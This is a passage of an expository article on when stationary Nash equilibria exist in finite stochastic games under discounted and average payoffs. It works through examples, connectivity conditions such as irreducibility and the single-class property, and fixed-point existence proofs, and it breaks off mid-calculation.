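# Stationary Nash equilibria in finite stochastic games: when they exist under discounted and average payoffs

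## Stochastic games, stationary strategies and the two payoff models

In a stochastic game, a fixed group of players plays in stages. At each stage, the game is in one of several states and every player chooses an action. The state and the actions determine each player's payoff at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. An action that lowers a player's current payoff can therefore still be worthwhile, because it makes a better state more likely. Neyman (2026) gives climate policy as an example in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*. Cutting emissions lowers a country's payoff today but makes a lasting move to a worse climate less likely, and a country's best choice depends on what the others do.

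In general, a player's choice of action may depend on everything that has happened so far. A *stationary strategy* instead has one set of action probabilities for each state, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state. As Vrieze points out in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, such a player has only as many rules to remember as there are states and needs to observe only the current state. A *profile* (one strategy for each player) of stationary strategies is a *stationary equilibrium* if no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A stationary equilibrium always exists if the players discount later rewards. If they care about the long-run average reward, existence depends on how the transitions connect the states.

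Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953; Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that in a discounted zero-sum game, where two players have directly opposed interests, both have optimal stationary strategies. In 1957 Gillette studied average rewards and found a class of zero-sum games in which stationary strategies are still enough, and a small game in which they are not. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi independently extended Shapley's discounted result to players whose interests need not be opposed. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, made the corresponding extension for average rewards, under a restriction on the transitions. Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, independently reached nearly the same results by a somewhat simpler argument.

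### The rules of play

A *finite* stochastic game has finitely many players, states and actions. In state s, player i has the action set Aᵢ(s), and an action profile a consists of one action for each player. When the players choose a in state s, each player i receives the reward rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, sets out the standard order of events. The players see the initial state s₁ and choose their actions simultaneously. Everyone then learns what the others did, the rewards follow, and chance selects s₂ according to p. The same steps repeat for ever. The *history* at stage t is the list (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ), which ends with the current state. A strategy assigns to every possible history a probability for each action that the player has in the current state. It is *pure* if all these probabilities are 0 or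 1, and stationary if they are the same for any two histories that end in the same state. (A player could also randomise once, before the start, over complete pure plans. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn this adds nothing, since the players remember all they have seen and done.)

The number of pure stationary strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state, so a player with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024. If strategies may depend on the history, a player has infinitely many pure strategies, even with two actions in a single state.

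The keep-or-send game is an example with two players and two states. Only player 1 chooses in state 1, and only player 2 chooses in state 2.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Chance of staying | Chance of switching state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
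| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each player can earn a steady 1 per stage by keeping the game in the state that player controls. Player 1 receives the larger reward of 3 only when player 2 keeps, and player 2 receives it only when player 1 sends. The rewards come from a game that Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. In their version, keep always stays in the current state and send always switches, so if both players keep, the game remains in its starting state forever. Here, the 0.1 chance of a slip ensures that play visits both states whatever the players do.

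### The Markov chain behind a stationary profile

Once every player has adopted a stationary strategy, the movement of the state is a *Markov chain*: the odds of the next state depend on the current state and on nothing earlier. To find these odds, let x(s, a) be the probability that the players' independent choices in state s produce the action profile a. The chance of moving from s to s′ is then

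P(s, s′) = Σₐ x(s, a) p(s′ | s, a),

and the expected reward of player i in state s is

rᵢ(s) = Σₐ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).

The transition probabilities P(s, s′) form a matrix P, and the rewards rᵢ(s) form a column vector rᵢ. The entries of Pⁿ are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in n steps, so Pⁿrᵢ lists player i's expected reward n stages after the start for each starting state. In the keep-or-send game, if player 1 sends with probability x and player 2 sends with probability y, the game leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8x and state 2 with probability 0.1 + 0.8y, which together determine P.

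### Discounted and average payoffs

An infinite stream of rewards needs some rule that turns it into a single payoff. Under *discounting*, a reward one stage later counts γ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Player i's payoff from starting state s is

(1 − γ) × the expected value of rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + γ² rᵢ(s₃, a₃) + …

The factor 1 − γ *normalises* the payoff. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so after multiplication they add up to 1, and a player who earns 5 at every stage has a payoff of exactly 5 whatever γ is. Without it, payoffs would grow without bound as γ approached 1 and nobody could compare them with averages. The factor has no effect on which strategies are best for a fixed γ. For a stationary profile the sum has a closed form:

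discounted payoffs = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ rᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1.

The *average payoff* is the limit, as N grows, of the expected mean reward over the first N stages. For a stationary profile it equals Qrᵢ, where Q is the limit of (I + P + P² + … + Pᴺ⁻¹)/N. Averaging is necessary because the powers of P need not converge. If both players send in the version without slips, the game alternates between the two states, so the probability of being in state 1 switches between 0 and 1 while its average tends to one half.

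Both payoffs are weighted averages of the stage rewards, and the discounted payoff is also a mixture of plain n-stage averages. Neyman (2026) notes that such a mixture exists for any weights that add up to 1 and never increase from one stage to the next. For discounting, the n-stage average has weight n(1 − γ)²γⁿ⁻¹ in the mixture, so the mean length is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) stages, or 199 stages at γ = 0.99.

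In the keep-or-send game, the discounted payoff approaches the average payoff as γ approaches 1. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. Player 1's normalised discounted payoff is then 2.7γ from state 1 and 3 − 0.3γ from state 2. With γ = 0.9 these are 2.43 and 2.73, so the starting state matters; with γ = 0.99 they are 2.673 and 2.703. The average payoff is 2.7 from either state. This convergence holds for any fixed stationary profile, but it can fail if the profile changes with γ, which causes much of the difficulty with average payoffs.

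Sorin and Vrieze both write λ for 1 − γ. Vrieze calls λ the discount factor, so in Vrieze's terminology players become more patient as the discount factor tends to 0.

### Recurrent and transient states

The long-run average depends on where the chain ends up. Once the chain enters a *recurrent class* of states, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in the class. All other states are *transient*, meaning the chain eventually stops visiting them.

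*Markov Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of Eilon Solan's textbook *A Course in Stochastic Game Theory* (2022), has a one-player example with three states. In state 1 the player can choose D, which gives a payoff of 5 and stays in state 1, or U, which gives a payoff of 10 and leads to state 2. In state 2 the player has no choice and receives 10, and the next state is state 1 with probability 1/10 and state 3 with probability 9/10. Play never leaves state 3, where the payoff is −100 at every stage.

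If the player always chooses D, states 1 and 3 each form a recurrent class and state 2 is transient. The average payoff is 5 from state 1 and −100 from state 3. From state 2 it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5, since the reward of 10 in state 2 comes only once and does not affect the average. If the player always chooses U, the chain may move between states 1 and 2 a few times, but it eventually reaches state 3 with probability 1. State 3 is then the only recurrent class, and the average payoff is −100 from every state. The number of recurrent classes therefore depends on the player's strategy.

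The same calculation works in any finite chain. Each recurrent class has a unique set of long-run frequencies q, one for each of its states, satisfying q = qP. The average payoff from any state in the class is the sum of the class's rewards weighted by these frequencies. From a transient state, the average payoff is the mean of the classes' average payoffs, weighted by the chance of ending in each class. With two connected states, the share of time spent in state 1 is the chance of leaving state 2 divided by the sum of the two chances of leaving.

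A game is *irreducible* if, under every stationary profile, every state can be reached from every other. The keep-or-send game is irreducible. A game is *single-class*, or unichain in many papers, if every stationary profile gives exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states. Neyman's 2026 paper also allows an irreducible game to have transient states, provided that the recurrent class is the same set of states under every pure stationary profile.

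### Equilibrium and the problem a single player faces

A stationary profile is an equilibrium if, for every player and every starting state, no other strategy gives that player a higher payoff while the others keep to theirs. The alternatives include history-dependent strategies, as the definition in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) specifies. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating, the profile is an *ε-equilibrium*. Requiring the equilibrium condition to hold from every starting state also ensures that no player would want to deviate later, even after events that the strategies make impossible. This is because, when everyone's strategy is stationary, the rest of the game after any history is equivalent to the game that starts in the current state.

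To check that stationary strategies form an equilibrium, it is enough to compare each player's strategy with that player's finitely many pure stationary strategies, although the definition allows infinitely many deviations. When the opponents' stationary strategies are fixed, the player faces a *Markov decision process*, a stochastic game with one player. Its reward and transition probabilities for each state and action are averages over what the opponents do in that state. Rogers based the existence proofs of 1969 on this observation. Every finite Markov decision process has a pure stationary strategy that is optimal from every starting state among all strategies, including those that use the history. This holds for both discounted and average payoffs. Neyman proves both cases in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, following work that David Blackwell published in 1962.

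For discounted payoffs, look for numbers w(s), one for each state, that satisfy

w(s) = maxₐ { (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) }.

Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate lists of numbers shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, w, and repeating the operation converges to it. Suppose the player takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Then (1 − γ) times the expected current reward plus γ times the expected w of the next state equals w of the current state. Under any other strategy, after any history, this sum is at most w of the current state. When the inequality for stage t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ and the results are added over all stages, every w term except w(s₁) cancels. No strategy therefore earns more than w(s₁), and the chosen strategy earns exactly that amount.

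Average payoffs require a further argument. The discounted payoff of a pure stationary strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios either coincide or cross finitely often. Since there are finitely many pure stationary strategies, one of them is optimal for every γ above some threshold. In the three-state example, U is the better choice in state 1 when γ is below about 0.224, and D is better for every γ above it. Neyman's chapter shows that, over the first k stages, no strategy can exceed the total payoff of the strategy that is optimal for γ near 1 by more than a constant independent of k. Any advantage per stage therefore shrinks to zero as k grows, so that strategy is also optimal for average payoffs.

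When a strategy uses the history, its average reward may not converge. Neyman's chapter describes a player who earns 1 from one action and 0 from the other, and alternates between them in blocks of rapidly growing length. A random event at the second stage decides which action comes first. The expected reward is one half at every later stage, yet in each play the running average keeps returning close to 0 and close to 1. Analysts have to choose how to score such a strategy, but the choice doesn't matter here because the optimal pure stationary strategy does at least as well even when its own averages are scored at their lowest long-run level and the other strategy's at their highest.

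To check a proposed stationary equilibrium, it is therefore enough to compare each player's payoff with what that player's pure stationary strategies would yield. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026), which studies games where each player decides when to stop, uses this shortcut. It defines an ε-equilibrium by stationary deviations alone and invokes the decision process to cover all other deviations. The opponents must be stationary, because if one of them reacted to the history, the current state would no longer determine the probabilities that the player faces.

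### Best replies in the keep-or-send game

Each player always has a pure best reply, but a pure equilibrium may not exist. In the keep-or-send game, each player has two pure stationary strategies, so there are four profiles to examine. The average payoffs follow from the share of time the game spends in each state.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Time in state 1 | Time in state 2 | Average payoff to player 1 | Average payoff to player 2 |
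|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| send | keep | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| send | send | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| keep | send | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

When both players keep, player 1 can raise their payoff from 2 to 2.7 by sending, because the game then spends nine tenths of its time in state 2, where player 1 receives 3 per stage if player 2 keeps. But if player 1 sends, player 2 gains 0.3 by sending the game straight back to collect the 3 again. Player 1 then gets nothing, and would get 0.9 by keeping. Once player 1 keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending and 0.5 by keeping, so both players are back to keeping. At each of the four profiles some player wants to change, so the game has no pure stationary equilibrium under average payoffs.

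It is also impossible for only one player to randomise in equilibrium. If the other player's strategy is pure, a player's average payoff either keeps rising or keeps falling as their own probability of sending increases from 0 to 1, so the better pure action beats every mixture. Both players must therefore send with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in any stationary equilibrium.

Zinkevich and colleagues found the same cycle of best replies in their version, with discounting at γ = 3/4, and were surprised that the players had to randomise. Here the players take turns and see everything, whereas in games such as matching pennies they randomise to hide a simultaneous choice. Shapley had already noted that both players have pure optimal stationary strategies in discounted zero-sum turn-taking games, so the need to randomise here arises because the players' interests are only partly opposed.

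Randomising solves the problem by making each player indifferent. In the version without slips, player 1 can secure a normalised payoff of 1 from state 1 by always keeping. Sending gives the same payoff only if the payoff from state 2 is 4/3, because the move delays that payoff by one stage and 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. If player 2 sends with probability y, player 1's payoff from state 2 is 1.75 − y, so y must be 5/12. The same reasoning for player 2 gives 1 + x/2 = 4/3, so player 1 sends with probability x = 2/3. These two probabilities form the only stationary equilibrium of that game.

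## Checking how the transitions connect the states

Fink and Takahashi's theorem for discounted payoffs, as Hansen and Nie state it, puts no restriction on the transitions. A similar theorem for average payoffs needs one, because otherwise a tiny change in strategy can move play into a different recurrent class. The usual restrictions all require some transitions, or sequences of transitions, to have positive probability. They differ in strength and in how easy they are to check.

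### Four kinds of positivity

From strongest to weakest, "positive transitions" can mean any of the following:

1. Every transition is positive: p(s′ | s, a) > 0 for all states s and s′ and every action profile a.
2. The game is irreducible: play can always get from any state to any other.
3. The game has an *unavoidable state*, which play reaches with probability 1 from every starting state under every stationary profile.
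4. The game is single-class: there is always exactly one recurrent class.

The keep-or-send game satisfies all four conditions, since each state has probability at least 0.1 of being the next one, whatever the players do. The version without slips satisfies none of them, because if both players keep, each state is its own recurrent class.

Each condition implies the next. If every transition probability is positive, play can reach any state in one step, so the game is irreducible. In an irreducible game every state is unavoidable, because a finite chain that can reach every state from every other keeps returning to each of them. An unavoidable state must belong to every recurrent class, since play that starts in a class never leaves it. Different recurrent classes share no states, so there can be only one.

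There are infinitely many stationary profiles, but checking the pure ones is enough. Call a set of states *closed* under a profile if play cannot leave it. A state is avoidable when some profile has a closed set that omits it, and irreducibility fails when some state is avoidable. The single-class property fails when some profile has two closed sets with no state in common. If a randomised profile has such closed sets, pick for each player in each state one action that the player uses there with positive probability. The resulting pure profile allows no transition that was impossible before, so the same sets are still closed. Rogers therefore states both the irreducible and the single-class assumption for pure profiles only. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*, a 2020 paper on detecting network intruders, does the same.

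Small games show that no two of the conditions are equivalent. If each of two states always leads to the other, the game is irreducible, but the probability of staying put is zero. If both states always lead to state 1, state 1 is unavoidable, but the game is not irreducible because play never returns to state 2.

A game can be single-class even if no state is unavoidable. Suppose there are three states, each controlled by a different player, who chooses which of the other two states comes next. Any two players can pass play back and forth forever and avoid the third state, so no state is unavoidable. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) notes that when transitions are deterministic, the single-class property means that no two cycles of possible moves are disjoint. This game is single-class because every cycle contains at least two states, and two disjoint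 cycles would need at least four states, while the game has only three.

"Ergodic" can refer to several of these conditions. *Ergodicity conditions for zero-sum games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2014) uses it for a Markov chain with one recurrent class and warns that other authors mean something stronger. *The Complexity of Ergodic Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) uses it for irreducible games. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also rules out periodic movement, such as alternating between two states, although such movement does not harm average payoffs.

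### The pruning test

A simple procedure determines whether play reaches a given set of target states under every profile:

1. Start with all the states outside the target.
2. Delete any state where every action profile has some chance of leading out of the remaining set, either to the target or to a state already deleted.
3. Repeat until there is no such state left.

If any states remain, each has an action profile that keeps play among them with certainty. Together, these action profiles form a pure stationary profile that avoids the target forever.

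If every state outside the target has been deleted, play reaches the target with probability 1. Let n be the number of states outside the target and m the smallest positive transition probability. From any deleted state, play moves to the target or to a state deleted earlier with probability at least m, whatever the players do. At most n such moves in a row lead to the target, so the probability of reaching it within n stages is at least mⁿ from any state. The probability of not having reached it after kn stages is at most (1 − mⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, and the expected time to reach it is at most n/mⁿ.

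This argument also covers strategies that depend on the history, so a state that is unavoidable under all stationary strategies is unavoidable under all strategies. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen's definition of an irreducible game, which refers to all strategies, is therefore equivalent to the definition that uses only stationary ones.

The choice of target determines what the test establishes:

| Target | Result if nothing remains |
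|---|---|
| Each state in turn | The game is irreducible, provided every run ends with nothing remaining |
| Some one state | That state is unavoidable, so the game is single-class |
| The set of terminal states | Termination is certain |

Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, give this procedure for a single decision-maker. It also works for games if one treats each action profile as a single action, because the test is whether the players could avoid the target if they all cooperated. The running time for one target is at most proportional to the size of the table of transition probabilities. Researchers who verify computer systems call the target together with the deleted states the *random attractor*, and *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) defines it by the same rule.

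Verification software relies on checks of this kind. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives algorithms that compute equilibria of games in which players want to reach certain states. When a player accumulates rewards until reaching a goal, the algorithms require that play reach that goal with probability 1 from every state under every profile. Otherwise, the computed values can oscillate instead of converging. Standard graph algorithms can check this condition, which did not restrict the paper's case studies.

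The test depends only on which transitions are possible. A modeller can therefore rely on the result without knowing whether a probability is 0.2 or 0.3, but needs to know whether it is 0 or 0.001.

### A four-state example

In state 1 of the following game, the players each choose left or right simultaneously. One player controls each of the other states.

| State | Who chooses | Choice | Next state |
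|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | same side | 2 |
| 1 | Both | different sides | 3 |
| 2 | Player 1 | fast | 3 |
| 2 | Player 1 | slow | 2 or 3, with probability 0.5 each |
| 3 | Player 2 | go | 4 |
| 3 | Player 2 | wait | 3 with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.1 |
| 4 | Player 1 | far | 1 |
| 4 | Player 1 | near | 3 |

With state 4 as the target, the set starts as states 1, 2 and 3. Both actions in state 3 may lead to state 4, so we delete state 3 first. State 1 stays for now because the players can move to state 2 by picking the same side. Both actions in state 2 may lead to state 3, which is no longer in the set, so we delete state 2 next. State 1 then leads only to deleted states, so we delete it too. The set is now empty, so state 4 is unavoidable and the game is single-class.

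The other targets give the following results:

| Target | States deleted, in order | States remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | none |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4 | none |
| 2 | none | 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 | none | 2, 3, 4 |

The game is not irreducible, because the players can avoid state 1 or state 2. For instance, if player 1 always chooses "near" in state 4, play eventually moves only between states 3 and 4. With the test, we don't need to examine the game's 32 pure stationary profiles one by one.

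The test does not depend on what happens after play reaches the target. If state 4 ended the game instead of leading back to states 1 and 3, the same three deletions would show that termination is certain. The bound n/mⁿ on the expected time to reach state 4 is 3/0.1³ = 3,000 stages, which is very loose here. The longest the players can take from state 1 is 13 stages on average: one to reach state 2, two to leave it and ten to leave state 3.

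Now suppose that slow always keeps play in state 2 and wait always keeps it in state 3. A profile that plays slow in state 2 and wait in state 3 then makes each of these states its own recurrent class, so the game is no longer single-class.

### Why the single-class property is hard to check

If some states remain whichever state is the target, the game may or may not be single-class. Feinberg and Yang show both outcomes with two one-player examples, each with four states. In the first, each action leads with certainty to one of the other three states. A player who always moves from 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 3 creates two recurrent classes, so the game is not single-class. In the second, each action leads to two of the other three states with probability one half each. Every recurrent class then has at least three of the four states, so there can be only one class. In both examples,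 the player can avoid any single state, and the graph of which states can follow which is the same.

Tsitsiklis (2007) proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that checking whether a game is unichain is NP-hard, even with one player. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every game. Given a pure profile with two recurrent classes, it can be easy to confirm that a game is not unichain, but finding such a profile may be hard.

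The proof starts from a standard hard problem: deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x₂ or not-x₄ or x₅", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Tsitsiklis converts the list into a one-player game with two central states, a and b. Each variable xᵢ has two states, tᵢ and fᵢ, where the player chooses to go to a or b. From a, play moves at random to any variable or clause, and from b, to any variable. After a variable, the player moves to tᵢ or fᵢ, and can choose differently depending on whether play came from a or b. After a clause, the player moves to the state for one of its three terms, which is tᵢ for xᵢ and fᵢ for not-xᵢ.

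Play visits a or b every third stage, so the game can have two recurrent classes only if a never leads to b and b never leads to a. For each variable, one of the states tᵢ and fᵢ must then return to a and the other to b. We call xᵢ true if tᵢ returns to a. A random move from a can select any clause, so every clause must contain a term whose state returns to a, meaning a true term. The game can therefore have two recurrent classes exactly when some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

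The check is easy when some action profile keeps play in a state z for certain, because Feinberg and Yang's pruning test, run with z as the target, then gives an exact answer. If other states remain after pruning, a single profile can keep play in z when it starts there and among the remaining states when it starts in one of them, so there are two recurrent classes. A game with one terminal state is therefore single-class exactly when termination is certain, and a game with two terminal states is never single-class. Feinberg and Yang also give a polynomial-time method for games with a state that is recurrent under every pure profile, such as the empty-buffer state in many queueing models.

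For one-player problems, Tsitsiklis recommends an easier condition, *weak accessibility*, which graph algorithms can check quickly. It requires that the player can get from any state to any other by some strategy, leaving aside states that are transient under every strategy. This is weaker than the single-class property, but it still ensures that the best average payoff is the same from every starting state.

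In a game, the other players may prevent a player from reaching some states. Federgruen, Vrieze and Wanrooy (1975), in *On the existence of discounted and average return equilibrium policies*, therefore require that each player be able to get from any state to any other, whatever stationary strategies the other players use. The keep-or-send game without slips fails this requirement, because player 1 cannot leave state 2 if player 2 always keeps. Their paper also gives a condition that allows several recurrent classes, provided the states that can be recurrent fall into fixed groups and every pure profile has exactly one recurrent class in each group. Two copies of the keep-or-send game with no transitions between them satisfy this condition. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, work with both irreducibility and a form of weak accessibility in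 games where the players are uncertain about the transition probabilities.

### Adding noise or restarts

If a game fails these conditions, a modeller can change its transitions until it satisfies them. One way is to add noise. With N states and a small ε > 0, replace each transition probability by

(1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε/N.

Every transition is then positive. The slips in the keep-or-send game are noise of this kind with ε = 0.2.

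Even small noise can have a large effect on average payoffs. If both players always keep in the version without slips, player 1's average payoff is 1 from state 1 and 3 from state 2. With any positive ε, play leaves each state with the same probability, ε/2, and spends half its time in each, so the average payoff is 2 from either state and remains 2 as ε tends to 0. *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games* (2020) explains that, as the noise in a Markov chain vanishes, long-run behaviour converges to that of the original chain if the recurrent classes stay the same, but may not if they change.

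For zero-sum games, Neyman cites a 2003 theorem by Solan that long-run values converge when the transition probabilities approach those of the original game. The theorem assumes that transitions with probability zero in the original game remain impossible, so it does not apply when noise gives any of them positive probability.

The other change is to add *restarts*. At each stage, with probability ε, play jumps to a fixed state z instead of following the usual transitions. This makes z unavoidable and the game single-class, but not necessarily irreducible, since players may still be able to avoid other states. If play can restart in any state, every transition probability becomes positive. A modeller can also restart play only after it ends, by sending each terminal state back to z. If play was certain to end, z is then unavoidable.

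Noise and restarts may be realistic, as when machines fail or a new round begins after each game. If the modeller adds them only to satisfy a theorem, the theorem gives an equilibrium of the altered game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original. For example, if play restarts in state z with probability ε at every stage, the average payoff of a stationary profile equals its normalised discounted payoff from z in the original game, with discount factor γ = 1 − ε. In the three-state example with actions D and U, restarting in state 1 with probability above about 0.776 therefore changes the best long-run choice from D to U.

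## Proving existence under discounted payoffs

Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, regardless of how its transitions connect the states. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a short proof that replaces the infinite-horizon game with a one-shot game for each state. A fixed-point theorem then provides strategies that are in equilibrium in all the one-shot games simultaneously.

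### The payoffs of a stationary profile

Let x be a stationary profile and xᵢ(s) the probabilities with which player i chooses among the actions in state s. Let Vᵢ(s) be player i's normalised discounted payoff when play starts in s and everyone follows x. This payoff combines today's expected reward with the discounted payoff from tomorrow's state:

Vᵢ = (1 − γ) rᵢ + γPVᵢ.

Solving for Vᵢ gives the formula from the first section, Vᵢ = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ rᵢ. The inverse exists for every profile because the only vector v satisfying v = γPv is zero. Each entry of Pv is a weighted average of the entries of v, so the largest absolute value in γPv is at most γ times the largest in v. Since γ < 1, the two vectors can be equal only if v = 0.

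The proof also requires the payoffs to change continuously with the profile. Rogers derives this from the formula: the entries of the inverse are ratios of polynomials in the players' probabilities, and the denominator, the determinant of I − γP, is never zero. In the keep-or-send game with γ = 3/4, for example, suppose player 1 sends with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Player 1's payoff from state 2 then exceeds their payoff from state 1 by

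(10 + 5x − 15y) / (8 + 12x + 12y).

The denominator is at least 8, so a small change in x or y can only cause a small change in this gap.

### A one-shot game in each state

Suppose that everyone will follow x from tomorrow on. Today's choice in state s is then a one-shot game, in which the action profile a gives player i

(1 − γ) rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′).

Let T(x) be the set of stationary profiles y in which every player uses, in every state, a best reply to the others' strategies under x in that state's one-shot game. T(x) may contain more than one profile because a player may have several best replies. A profile x that belongs to T(x) is a *fixed point* of T. At a fixed point, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' in every state, so x gives a Nash equilibrium of each state's one-shot game.

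Let X be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in Euclidean space, where convex means that X contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let T assign to every point of X a nonempty convex subset of X, and let T have a *closed graph*: if points xₙ converge to x, points yₙ converge to y, and each yₙ belongs to T(xₙ), then y belongs to T(x). Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that T has a fixed point, meaning a point x of X that belongs to T(x).

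The set of stationary profiles meets the conditions on X. A profile is a finite list of probabilities that are at least 0 and add up to 1 for each player and state. The set of these lists is closed and bounded, and it is convex because any weighted average of two lists is also in the set. If the players could use only pure strategies, the set would not be convex, and a fixed point might not exist. In matching pennies, one player would gain by switching from any pure profile.

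T(x) is nonempty because each player has finitely many actions in each state, so at least one is best. It is convex because a player's one-shot payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the best replies are exactly the mixtures of the best actions. Any weighted average of two such mixtures is another.

To show that T has a closed graph, suppose xₙ converges to x and yₙ converges to y, with yₙ in T(xₙ) for every n. In each state, player i's payoff from yₙ against the others' strategies in xₙ is at least as high as the payoff from any other action. Both sides of this inequality are continuous in the profiles because the continuation payoffs Vᵢ are. The inequality therefore holds in the limit, so y belongs to T(x). This step requires continuity, and average payoffs can be discontinuous.

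### Why the fixed point resists every deviation

Let x be a fixed point. If player i uses their strategy in x, their payoff in the one-shot game in state s is Vᵢ(s), by the equation for Vᵢ. No other action yields more. Now let player i deviate to an arbitrary strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, while the others continue with x. After any history that ends in sₜ, player i's next choice satisfies

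(1 − γ) × expected rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × expected Vᵢ(sₜ₊₁) ≤ Vᵢ(sₜ).

The history may influence which action player i chooses, but it does not affect the one-shot game, because the others' strategies depend only on the state. The inequality has the same form as the single-player inequality in the first section, so the same cancellation over all stages shows that the deviation earns at most Vᵢ(s₁), the payoff from following x. This holds for every player and every starting state, so x is a stationary equilibrium.

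The proof still works if the players have different discount factors, with each player's own factor replacing γ in that player's payoffs. Sorin notes that it also works with infinitely many actions, provided the action sets are compact (for subsets of Euclidean space, closed and bounded) and the rewards and transition probabilities are jointly continuous in the actions.

### Other ways to set up the fixed point

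Rogers also uses Kakutani's theorem, but matches each profile with the players' best replies in the whole game instead of in the one-shot games. The two can differ. Take a single player with γ = 0.9 and two states, A and B. In A, the player can stay for a reward of 1 or go to B for a reward of 0. In B, they can work for a reward of 10 and remain there, or return to A for a reward of 0. Suppose x is to stay in A and return from B, which gives payoffs of 1 from A and 0.9 from B. In the one-shot games, the best replies are to stay in A, since going yields only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and to work in B. But in the whole game, the best reply is to go to B and work there forever, which yields 9 from A.

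Despite this difference, both maps have the same fixed points, the stationary equilibria. If a player could gain by deviating from x in one of the one-shot games, they could also gain in the whole game by deviating once in that state and then returning to x, so x would not be an equilibrium.

Showing that the set of best replies is convex takes more work with Rogers's map, because a player's payoff in the whole game is not linear in their probabilities. Suppose two stationary strategies are both optimal against the other players' strategies. They yield the same payoffs V, which satisfy V = (1 − γ)r + γPV with each strategy's r and P. If the player mixes the two strategies in the same proportion in every state, r and P become the corresponding weighted averages, so V also satisfies the equation for the mixture. The equation has only one solution, so the mixture yields V and is optimal. Rogers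 also shows that every optimal stationary strategy is a mixture of optimal pure ones.

Takahashi's original proof treats payoffs and strategies as separate unknowns. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes the proof's map, which takes a stationary profile and a guess at every player's payoff from each state. The map replaces the guess with the highest one-shot payoff each player can obtain in each state, and the profile with the strategies that obtain it. At a fixed point, the guess equals the payoffs that the profile yields. The map avoids inverting a matrix, and the paper adapts it to determine how hard it is to compute an equilibrium. Takahashi allowed infinitely many actions and therefore needed a more general fixed-point theorem than Kakutani's.

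A proof with an ordinary function is also possible. MIT's *Stochastic Games Supplement* uses Brouwer's theorem, by which every continuous function from a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. Let qᵢ(s, a) be player i's payoff from playing a once in state s and then following x, and let

gᵢ(s, a) = max{0, qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)}

be the gain from doing so, if there is one. The function replaces the probability xᵢ(s, a) of each action with

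(xᵢ(s, a) + gᵢ(s, a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions in s. This shifts probability towards actions that would improve the player's payoff, and it does so continuously. Since Vᵢ(s) is the average of qᵢ(s, a) over the actions the player uses, at least one of those actions yields no more than this average and has a gain of zero. At a fixed point, the probability of that action does not change, so the denominator must be 1. All gains are therefore zero, and x is an equilibrium by the same argument as before.

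Kakutani's theorem can also be used to prove existence when players care about risk as well as expected payoffs. In *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019), each player evaluates today's cost plus the discounted cost from the next state using a risk measure instead of an expectation. The proof shows that each player's best-reply problem has a unique solution in costs and that these costs are continuous, then applies Kakutani's theorem.

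### The solution of the keep-or-send game

None of these proofs gives a formula for the equilibrium, but the keep-or-send game is small enough to solve by hand. Let γ = 3/4, and let w₁ and w₂ be player 1's payoffs from states 1 and 2. In the one-shot game in state 1, player 1 obtains

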